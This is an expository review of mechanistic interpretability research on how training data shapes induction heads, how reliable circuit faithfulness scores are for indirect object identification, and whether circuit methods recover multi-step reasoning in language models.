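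with *H<sub>h</sub>* estimated by EK-FAC for those weights alone. A positive score means that giving *z* more weight in training should make the head attend more to the previous token.

The measure for an induction head has to cover copying as well as attention. Chen and colleagues build sequences that repeat a random block of tokens, so when a token recurs, the right prediction is the token that followed it last time. They measure how much the head's output directly raises that token's logit. All four of the head's matrices contribute, so they add one score for the queries and keys, one for the values and one for the output matrix.

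They tested the scores on four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of models with a documented training procedure. They looked at the period early in training when each head forms. For the induction head of the smallest model, they scored about a million training sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. They then trained the model again with one of two changes:

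- **Deletion:** the model still processes the selected sequences, but the program masks their gradients, so the model learns nothing from them.
- **Duplication:** the model sees extra copies of the selected sequences.

Deleting the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Doing this with random sequences had little effect. Chen and colleagues also duplicated a stricter control set, which contained the same repeated two- and three-word phrases and matched the selected data in factors such as source. This set helped less than the one chosen by influence, so the method does more than find repeated phrases.

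The most influential sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, lists of database entries and nonsense strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This fits the heads' role in continuing repeated patterns. Sequences that Chen and colleagues selected for one induction head also affected the others, but had much lower influence scores for other kinds of heads.

They also had a language model extract patterns from the top sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10–16%. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns from the 14-million-parameter model, but only to 0.521 with its own.

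### What the interventions establish

The examples that Chen and colleagues selected change how quickly the induction head forms, but a head of this kind seems to develop from ordinary text anyway. Models with and without the intervention eventually reached similar scores, and an induction head still developed when the researchers masked a random 95% of the sequences in the period. This is a weaker conclusion than Chen and colleagues draw when they say that deletion confirms the selected examples are "necessary" for the circuit to develop. Elsewhere in the paper, they say much the same as the weaker conclusion, describing the head's formation as a collective property of the training data.

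Chen and colleagues' claim about in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions, also warrants caution. They measured it as the drop in loss between the start of a text and its 500th token. This measure improved when they changed the training data to strengthen induction heads and worsened when they changed it to weaken them. But repetitive training text might also teach other components to use the context, so the experiment doesn't prove that the induction heads caused the change. They acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible.

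The method also measures only an example's direct effect on the chosen head's weights. An induction head relies on a previous token head, so a document that helped form the previous token head could be essential to the mechanism and still get a low score for the induction head. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened, so a single head may not represent the whole mechanism. Chen and colleagues scored examples for models with up to 7 billion parameters, but at that size they only read the top-scoring examples and did no retraining.

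### Shifts in the data and scores for a prompt

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects data and components using susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds when the mix of data shifts slightly, for example towards more computer code. Mechanistic data attribution requires researchers to specify in advance what a head does, because they have to write a measure of it. Susceptibilities could help when researchers don't know what a head does, since heads that respond alike to many shifts may have related functions. Chen and colleagues describe this line of work as primarily observational. It finds associations between data patterns and the emergence of induction heads, whereas retraining on altered data tests whether the data has an effect.

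Both approaches keep the behaviour under study, such as a previous token head's attention, separate from the data that might explain it, such as a LaTeX document. SICAF scores a prompt's tokens against their own loss, so the calculation does not separately measure what a head does.

For a circuit like the one for indirect object identification (IOI), a researcher could use influence functions to score documents in a public training corpus by their estimated effect on a name mover head's attention from END to IO. The highest-scoring documents may have taught the head to attend to the right name, and retraining the model without them would test whether they did.

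## Does a faithful circuit show how the model computes its answer?

Circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) often get high faithfulness scores. Whether they also describe what GPT-2 does depends on what researchers substitute for activity outside the circuit, how the circuit behaves on prompts GPT-2 gets wrong, whether a different circuit would score as well, and whether the intervention itself produced the effect.

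### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates everything outside it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) on GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and three automatically discovered circuits. For mean ablation, they used averages over 128 sentences that had the same template but three different names. For resampling, they used the activity from one such sentence. For optimal ablation, they used constants trained to make the circuit's output match the model's as closely as possible.

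| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG-KL, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The 26 heads score close to 1 under mean ablation but lose more than a third of the performance under resampling. The Edge Pruning circuit is the worst match of the four under mean ablation and the best under resampling. It had an advantage under resampling because the researchers chose it and the EAP-IG-KL circuit for scoring at least 0.85 with that method.

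The two ablations probably differ so much because an average over 128 sentences contains very little about any particular name. A single sentence contains particular names, so resampling adds misleading information as well as removing the right information. The low score shows that the parts of the model outside the circuit can affect the answer, even if they don't disturb it on ordinary prompts.

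But resampling isn't always the harsher test. Zhang, Geng and colleagues also used a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The manual circuit's score on that task fell from 1.017 under mean ablation to 0.765 under resampling, while one ACDC circuit's score rose from 0.729 to 0.918.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how much of the model the experimenter leaves running. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a search selected only the edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6, the source-level test would let head 5.5 influence everything after it. Source-level evaluation raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues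 used the looser kind of test, keeping whole heads with all their connections.

The choice of ablation seems to be part of the question. Wang and colleagues wanted to study the names, and averages from the same template remove the names but keep the grammar. A claim such as "these heads account for 96% of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the ablation used. Treating the ablation as part of the question also doesn't explain the drop under resampling.

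### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

GPT-2 small sometimes ranks "John" above "Mary" when the answer is "Mary". A circuit that explains how the model chooses should make the same errors on the same prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues found only 884 such errors in 100,000 prompts, and whether a circuit reproduces so few barely affects its average score. So they measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

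| Circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG-KL | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit agrees with GPT-2 on almost 99% of all prompts but reproduces only about one in six of GPT-2's errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of them. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half because they usually give the right answer where GPT-2 doesn't. They are therefore better described as circuits for doing the task correctly than as accounts of GPT-2's behavior on it.

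The manual circuit matches a much smaller share of the model's errors than of its correct answers, and small margins explain very little of this gap. If the model prefers "John" by a tiny margin, a tiny difference between circuit and model is enough to change the answer, so the circuit could miss more errors just because their margins are smaller. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with correct answers that the model had given by nearly the same margin. On those pairs, the manual circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Small margins explain more of the gap in some larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with small margins, below the 54.9% it matched among errors.

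Another possibility is that search algorithms see too few errors to find the components behind them. However, in a test where Gemma-2-2B got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong, a circuit with 1% of the edges still matched more of the correct answers (80.3%) than of the errors (54.4%). For IOI, giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

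The gap doesn't always appear. On the Python task, an EAP-IG-KL circuit with 500 edges matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, so it matched both at similar rates but neither very well.

### What the missing heads do

To find out where the IOI errors come from, Zhang, Geng and colleagues added heads back to the manual circuit. They treated each head at each position as a separate candidate, which gave 3,574 possible additions. At each step, they used gradients to pick a few promising candidates, then tested these directly on the training prompts. The scoring favoured additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised large additions and any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers. Afterwards they removed the unnecessary additions, which left 63.

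On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 32 of 225 (14.2%) to 169 (75.1%), while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Adding random heads with a similar structure instead reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to cause the same loss on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. So the improvement doesn't come just from a bigger circuit or a general bias towards "John".

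The researchers then traced how the additions produce the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two routes, both through heads already in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The first starts at the object, which is "bone" in the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The model answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads bring in information from "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on from the second "Courtney". The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

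When the researchers inserted only the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries, the original circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information that the added heads take from the object with what they would have taken from "snack" restored the right answer on 107 prompts. With the S-inhibition heads held at their earlier values, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much, but not all, of the object's effect therefore passes through S-inhibition. Nobody knows which property of a bone causes the effect.

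The second route starts at the correct name. Five heads in layer 0 alter the vector at the IO position, and later MLPs change it further, which affects how easily the name movers find the name. Inserting the changed keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, whereas changing the keys at either mention of the subject reproduced none. In Zhang, Geng and colleagues' example, a name mover retrieves "Katie" less, a negative name mover retrieves it more, and the model answers "Vanessa". This might help explain why the failures that ronakrm found cluster on particular names, with "Katie" as the indirect object in one of the worst pairs, but the two studies did not compare their prompts.

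These results suggest that the original circuit is incomplete rather than wrong, because the same heads produce the errors when they receive different inputs. But the extended circuit has 89 nodes instead of 26 and still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors. On a further 5,200 prompts, the loss in correct answers doubled to 0.85 points. Reproducing errors is also only a test of outputs, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. The tracing experiments are stronger evidence about mechanism than the rise to 75.1% of errors reproduced.

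### One task, several circuits

More than one circuit may pass all of these tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model reads something like "A B C D … A B C" and should answer "D". The tokens came from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixed control. Running ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

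The circuits looked specialised because they differed in their edges and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Internal representations could also be swapped between bands. Repeated ACDC runs on the same band gave different circuits. The most natural explanation is that several sets of edges can perform the task and ACDC returns one of them.

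The same pipeline did find a difference in a control experiment, where small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The resulting circuits differed in function as well as structure. The main result doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component, because the circuits don't separate token positions or the parts of a component.

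Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem, where one circuit contains several mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of addition problems and prompts that list which object is in which box, then ask what one box contains. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found for each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits and 70% appeared in just one. The mixed circuit was therefore mostly two circuits combined, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

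This could also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two or with different syntax, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs they tested, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. Franco and colleagues (2026) also found that IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so their circuit may combine several ways of solving the task.

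Some of these failures may be only weak evidence that the model computes the two variants differently. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure. Their circuits also kept only the top 5% of edges by estimated importance, so a circuit could fail to transfer because the search dropped an edge that mattered more in the other variant, even if the model computes both in the same way. They also treat one-way transfer as compatible with one mechanism containing the other.

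Together, the two studies show that comparing lists of edges isn't enough to tell whether two circuits reflect the same computation, and that one has to run each circuit on the other's prompts. The copying circuits had different edges but worked on each other's inputs. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

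### Circuits that matter for every task

If a circuit describes how a model does IOI, removing it should hurt IOI more than it hurts addition. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models and six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the task's prompts.

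With EAP-IG scores, these circuits were very consistent from prompt to prompt. In the median case, 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit.

Splitting the MLPs into individual neurons reversed the results. Removing a task's own neurons then did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit. The exception was IOI, where removing the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

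Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The lack of specificity mostly involves MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Setting a whole MLP to zero is likely to damage almost anything a model does, so the finding counts most against circuits that include many MLPs. One example is the EAP-IG circuit in the 2025 self-influence study by Zhang, Hu and Wang, which already included 11 of GPT-2's 12 MLPs at 100 edges. The finding counts less against Wang and colleagues' circuit, which contains only attention heads.

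Heads can also serve several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also appear in its circuit for a task about the colours of objects, and interprets this overlap as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component might be shared only because everything depends on it. They also consider the more optimistic possibility that models generalise well because they reuse the same operations. If so, it would be a mistake to expect each task to have its own circuit.

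### Training the same model again

Circuits can also differ between models that behave alike. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. All six prefer the right name on at least 98.9% of IOI prompts.

Their test uses two prompts with the same two names, one repeating "John" and the other repeating "Mary". They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at END on the first prompt with the same heads' outputs at END on the second. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. For each model, they picked the 14 most influential heads, tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

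GPT-2 small needed three heads, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are all S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each of the other five models needed only two, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so the different head numbers in these pairs don't matter, but the differences in count and depth are real. The later heads might be name movers, but the swap alone doesn't show that they are.

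The exact head counts deserve less weight than the title suggests. GPT-2 small's three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, just above the cutoff. With a 95% cutoff, GPT-2 small needs four heads, two of the other models need three, and the remaining three still need two. He et al. make a similar point about sample sizes. When the best set was half a percentage point below the cutoff, testing every candidate set on the same 100 prompts led to accepting a false claim 38% of the time. Verifying GPT-2 small's three heads with a guaranteed error rate took a median of about 94,000 interventions, compared with 391 for the model with the clearest result.

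The swap also leaves the rest of the model running, so it identifies heads that are enough to switch the answer rather than a complete circuit. It doesn't show how the information reached those heads. The five newer models share a training recipe that OpenAI's model didn't use, so the random seed may not be the only reason they differ from it.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found more similarity between models, with consistent IOI circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. During training, different heads sometimes took over a function, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results if models tend to use the same kinds of heads but differ in how many they have and how the work is divided among them. In that case, the finding that GPT-2 has heads that steer attention away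 from the repeated name may generalise to other models, but the finding that three heads carry this signal probably won't.

### A patch can open an unused route

All of these tests rely on the assumption that an intervention reveals what the model normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda challenged this for one kind of patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Researchers sometimes patch one direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole vector, hoping to isolate a single piece of information, such as the position of the repeated name. The patch can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction to carry the information.

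For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, *u* and *v*. *u* is 1 when the first name is repeated and −1 when the second is, but nothing later in the model uses *u*. Later layers do use *v*, but *v* is 0 on every real prompt. We can therefore read from the layer which name is repeated, even though the layer has no effect on the answer.

Now patch the diagonal direction, which mixes *u* and *v* equally. The original activation is (1, 0) and the one from the other prompt is (−1, 0). Replacing only the diagonal part gives

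$$(1,0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,-1)$$

so *v* is now −1 and the output changes. It looks as if the diagonal carries the information about the repeated name. In fact, the patch has used the difference in *u* to push *v* to a value it never normally takes. Patching the whole layer would give (−1, 0), with *v* still at 0 and no effect on the answer. A part that has a larger effect than the whole is therefore a warning sign.

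Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated the problem on IOI and on factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed their interpretation in a published reply, arguing that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how the directions were trained and tested. Both groups accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often the problem misleads researchers.

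Wang and colleagues mostly patched the complete outputs of attention heads, so the illusion doesn't directly affect their circuit. It matters more for claims that a direction inside a head or MLP stores a particular fact about the sentence.

### Backup heads or standing counterweights?

Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, saw other heads compensate, and inferred that the model had backup name movers. Later researchers found similar compensation in other models. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw it between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

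Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components constantly push against an earlier one. When a researcher removes the earlier component, they say, this opposition shrinks, so the removal damages the answer less than expected without any other component switching on.

A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead change the earlier component's signal by degrees. Each prompt has a matched partner of the opposite class. A dose λ of 1 leaves the component's activity alone, −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between. At each dose, they measure how much a later component *r* contributes to the right answer. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. They found something closer to a straight line:

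$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose own<sub>*r*</sub> is 0.1 and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is −0.3. The component contributes −0.2 in the intact model, 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.4 at a dose of −1. It responds to the earlier component in the same way in all three states, but someone who compared only the first two would see it go from harmful to helpful and could easily call it a backup. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

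Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, although the researcher doesn't choose them. If a component's activity is 5 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, the halfway point is 3, and setting the activity to 0 is a dose of −1.5. Zero ablation would then reverse the signal, and by more than the partner prompt does, rather than just remove it.

Most of the evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

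For IOI, Ahmad and colleagues varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that 10.7 suppresses words that earlier heads already predict. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", 10.7 has less to suppress.

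The other negative name mover, 11.10, was an exception. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, a straight line explained 97% of the variance in 11.10's response, up from 41%.

The circuit's layout is another reason to doubt the word "backup". Two of the eight backup name movers, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and the three name movers that Wang and colleagues removed are in layers 9 and 10. A head receives input only from earlier layers, so removing the name movers can't change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Any contribution these two heads make after the knockout was either there before or depends on how later parts of the model process their output.

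The IOI result is much less secure than the paper's title implies. It covers one model and ten heads, and which heads pass depends on the analysis. Under a different reference convention, all ten fit the line. Without the data from the intact model, two heads that had passed no longer do, and one head passes even though the name movers can't influence it. The doses used to check the lines also fall between those used to fit them, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. A straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that every backup head works this way.

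Under both explanations, ablation can make an important name mover look dispensable, because the measured effect combines the loss of the head's own contribution with the response of later heads. The explanations differ on what those later heads do when the intact model processes an ordinary sentence. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, their role isn't to take over when a name mover fails, and a circuit diagram that labels them as backups describes their behavior under ablation rather than in the intact model.

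## Do circuit methods find the intermediate steps of problems that need them?

The indirect object identification (IOI) task is a weak test of whether circuit methods can find reasoning steps. Its only intermediate result is which name occurs twice, and in a sentence with two names, knowing that "John" occurs twice amounts to knowing that the answer is "Mary". If a researcher alters the signal for the repeated name and the answer flips, the signal could be a step towards the answer or just an early version of it, because the task has no separate sub-answer to read out and change.

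Compare "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and a person would get there by way of Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Because Texas and Austin are different things, a researcher can change one and predict the effect on the other. This allows a stronger test:

1. Name the intermediate result that the problem requires.
2. Find where the model represents it.
3. Replace it with the value from another prompt, such as California, and leave the input alone.
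4. Check whether the answer changes to the one the remaining steps predict, which here is Sacramento.

Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California is a more specific test than ablating it, because many kinds of damage would make the model do worse, but very few would make it answer "Sacramento". The test can still mislead in both directions. If the replacement already encodes "Sacramento", the model can give that answer without taking another step. If the answer doesn't change, the researcher may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may be able to reach Austin without using Texas.

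### Reasoning trees in attention patterns

Zhang, Hu and Wang based their self-influence study on the idea that language models solve problems through implicit reasoning trees. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such trees in attention patterns. In their simplest task, GPT-2 had to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, with *k* from 1 to 8. For *k* = 3, the leaves of the tree are the three smallest numbers and the root is the third smallest. GPT-2 never got the answer right without fine-tuning, so they fine-tuned a separate copy for each *k*. These copies were right 91% to nearly 100% of the time.

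Their probe used the attention from the last token to each number, averaged over the heads in a layer, to predict which numbers were among the *k* smallest and which of those was the answer. They chose a nearest-neighbour classifier, which only compares each attention pattern with similar labelled ones, so that the probe would not learn to solve the task itself. On a scale where 0 is an untrained network's score and 100 is perfect, the fine-tuned models scored 77 to 94 for picking the numbers and 88 to 98 for placing them in the tree. The original GPT-2 scored at most 26 and 21, respectively.

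The order in which information becomes recoverable across the layers fits a two-step process. Attention in the early layers was enough to pick out most of the *k* smallest numbers, but the probe could not reliably identify the answer among them until layer 10.

Probe scores don't establish whether the model uses what the probe finds, and for the larger model LLaMA 7B they were a poor guide to accuracy. In ProofWriter, a set of small theorem-proving problems, the model judges whether a claim follows from a list of facts and rules. As the list grew from 4 statements to 24, the probe's score for picking the useful statements fell from 45 to 9, but the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. On science exam questions, the probe scored above 96, but the model answered only about 56% correctly. The trees were also shallow, because Hou and colleagues kept only ProofWriter problems with at most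 one inference.

The only causal check was on the number task. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular rank caused a large drop in accuracy, whereas removing the 40% that focused most on particular places in the list made little difference. GPT-2 therefore needs heads that attend by size. Testing the tree itself would require changing which numbers the early layers pick out as the three smallest, then checking whether the model answers with the largest of the new three.

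### A small transformer that searches backwards

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*) had a better chance of finding a complete algorithm because they trained their model only to find paths in trees. The model has six layers, with one attention head per layer. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and it has to output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

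The difficulty is at the start. To choose the right branch at the root, the model must work out which branch contains the goal, and it has only one pass through its layers to do so. Suppose the path is 3 → 8 → 5 → 12. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works backwards from 12, as follows (counting layers from one):

1. In layer 1, the head copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, so the position for 12 now also records 5. It also copies the goal, 12, to the final position.
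2. In layer 2, the head at the final position finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies its start node, 5.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 8.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies 3. This is the current node, so 8 is the next one on the path.

The claim is easy to test here because the intermediate results are specific nodes in specific layers. Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges. Whereas exchanging Texas for California changes the intermediate result, this experiment keeps it and changes everything else, so the answer should stay the same.

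With five layers, the model can climb at most five edges, but some goals are further away. For these, it also climbs from other nodes in the tree in parallel, using positions with no useful information of their own, such as commas. It later joins the partial paths at the final position. Patching the comma-like positions with activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

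The last two layers also contain a shortcut that raises the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves. This is a sensible guess when the goal is still several steps away, because a path cannot continue past a leaf.

This model works step by step when the goal is near, and also uses parallel searches and guesswork when it is far. Its accuracy does not reveal this difference. When Brinkmann and colleagues applied the step-by-step hypothesis to all six layers on longer paths, the scrubbed model gave wrong answers with high confidence, which exposed the other mechanisms.

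The model also computes the path from goal to root, the reverse of the order in which it outputs it, so a researcher who expected the layers to follow the path from root to goal would have misread them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on the same problem. These models have to write out the backward path before reversing it, so they use longer text instead of extra layers.

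The experiment is limited evidence about large language models, because a model with one head per layer and a single task is about as easy to analyze as a transformer can be. Brinkmann and colleagues also analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although they had trained the model on shuffled lists. The result does show that circuit methods can recover a multi-step algorithm when a model has one.

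### Two facts in a row

For pretrained models, researchers have mostly used questions that chain two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge" between the two facts, and then from him to Yoko Ono.

A model could also guess the answer from part of the prompt, so Biran and colleagues dropped any prompt that the model still completed correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They also kept only prompts for which the model correctly named the song's performer when asked directly. These checks remove obvious shortcuts, though not necessarily all of them.

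To find the bridge, they used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own activations. They took the vector at the end of "Imagine" and pasted it into another prompt, a list of names followed by short descriptions. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present. They looked for the final answer in the same way at the last token of the question. The table gives results for four of their six models. The middle columns show percentages for questions the model answered correctly, and the numbers in brackets are the average layer where the entity first appeared.

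| Model | Number of layers | Bridge found | Answer found | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 71% (16.9) | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 74% (13.5) | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 86% (30.7) | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 80% (14.1) | 56–66% |

In every model the bridge appeared earlier than the answer, so Biran and colleagues concluded that the two steps happen in sequence. They also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token in groups of seven layers, and found signs that information travels between them mostly in the middle layers.

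The last column comes from an experiment that Biran and colleagues call back-patching. If a model finds John Lennon in too late a layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to process the vector. This corrected many wrong answers, which supports their explanation. However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

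There are other reasons for caution about the sequence. Patchscopes passes the vector through further layers, so the model might turn "the performer of Imagine" into John Lennon only while describing it. The bridge was also often present when the model failed. In Pythia 6.9B, Biran and colleagues found it for 78% of the questions the model got wrong and 75% of those it got right. At the last token of the question, where the model should need the bridge to find the answer, the bridge appeared later than the answer on average in three of the six models. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they neither contradict nor support the proposed order.

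Biran and colleagues did not test whether swapping John Lennon for another performer would make the model name that performer's spouse. They describe the pathway as prominent and say others most likely exist.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did make such a replacement in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used the question about Dallas to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

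The researchers first built a stand-in for the model by training a network of 30 million "features" to imitate its MLPs. They used features because each neuron responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. Features are active less often than neurons, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.

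In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". A second path leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas". The model therefore seems to do the two-step reasoning and use a shortcut at the same time.

Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

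To find replacement features, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although regions that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

This is the clearest positive result for the stronger test in a commercial language model. The features labelled "California" may still partly encode Sacramento, since they came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento. One could check by inserting the same features into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If they represent California, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

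The result also doesn't show how much of the model's normal answer depends on Texas. Suppressing one group of features and forcing another on can overpower a shortcut that contributes a lot to the undisturbed model's answer. To measure the shortcut, a researcher would have to block the path through Texas without putting another state in its place, and see how much support for "Austin" remains.

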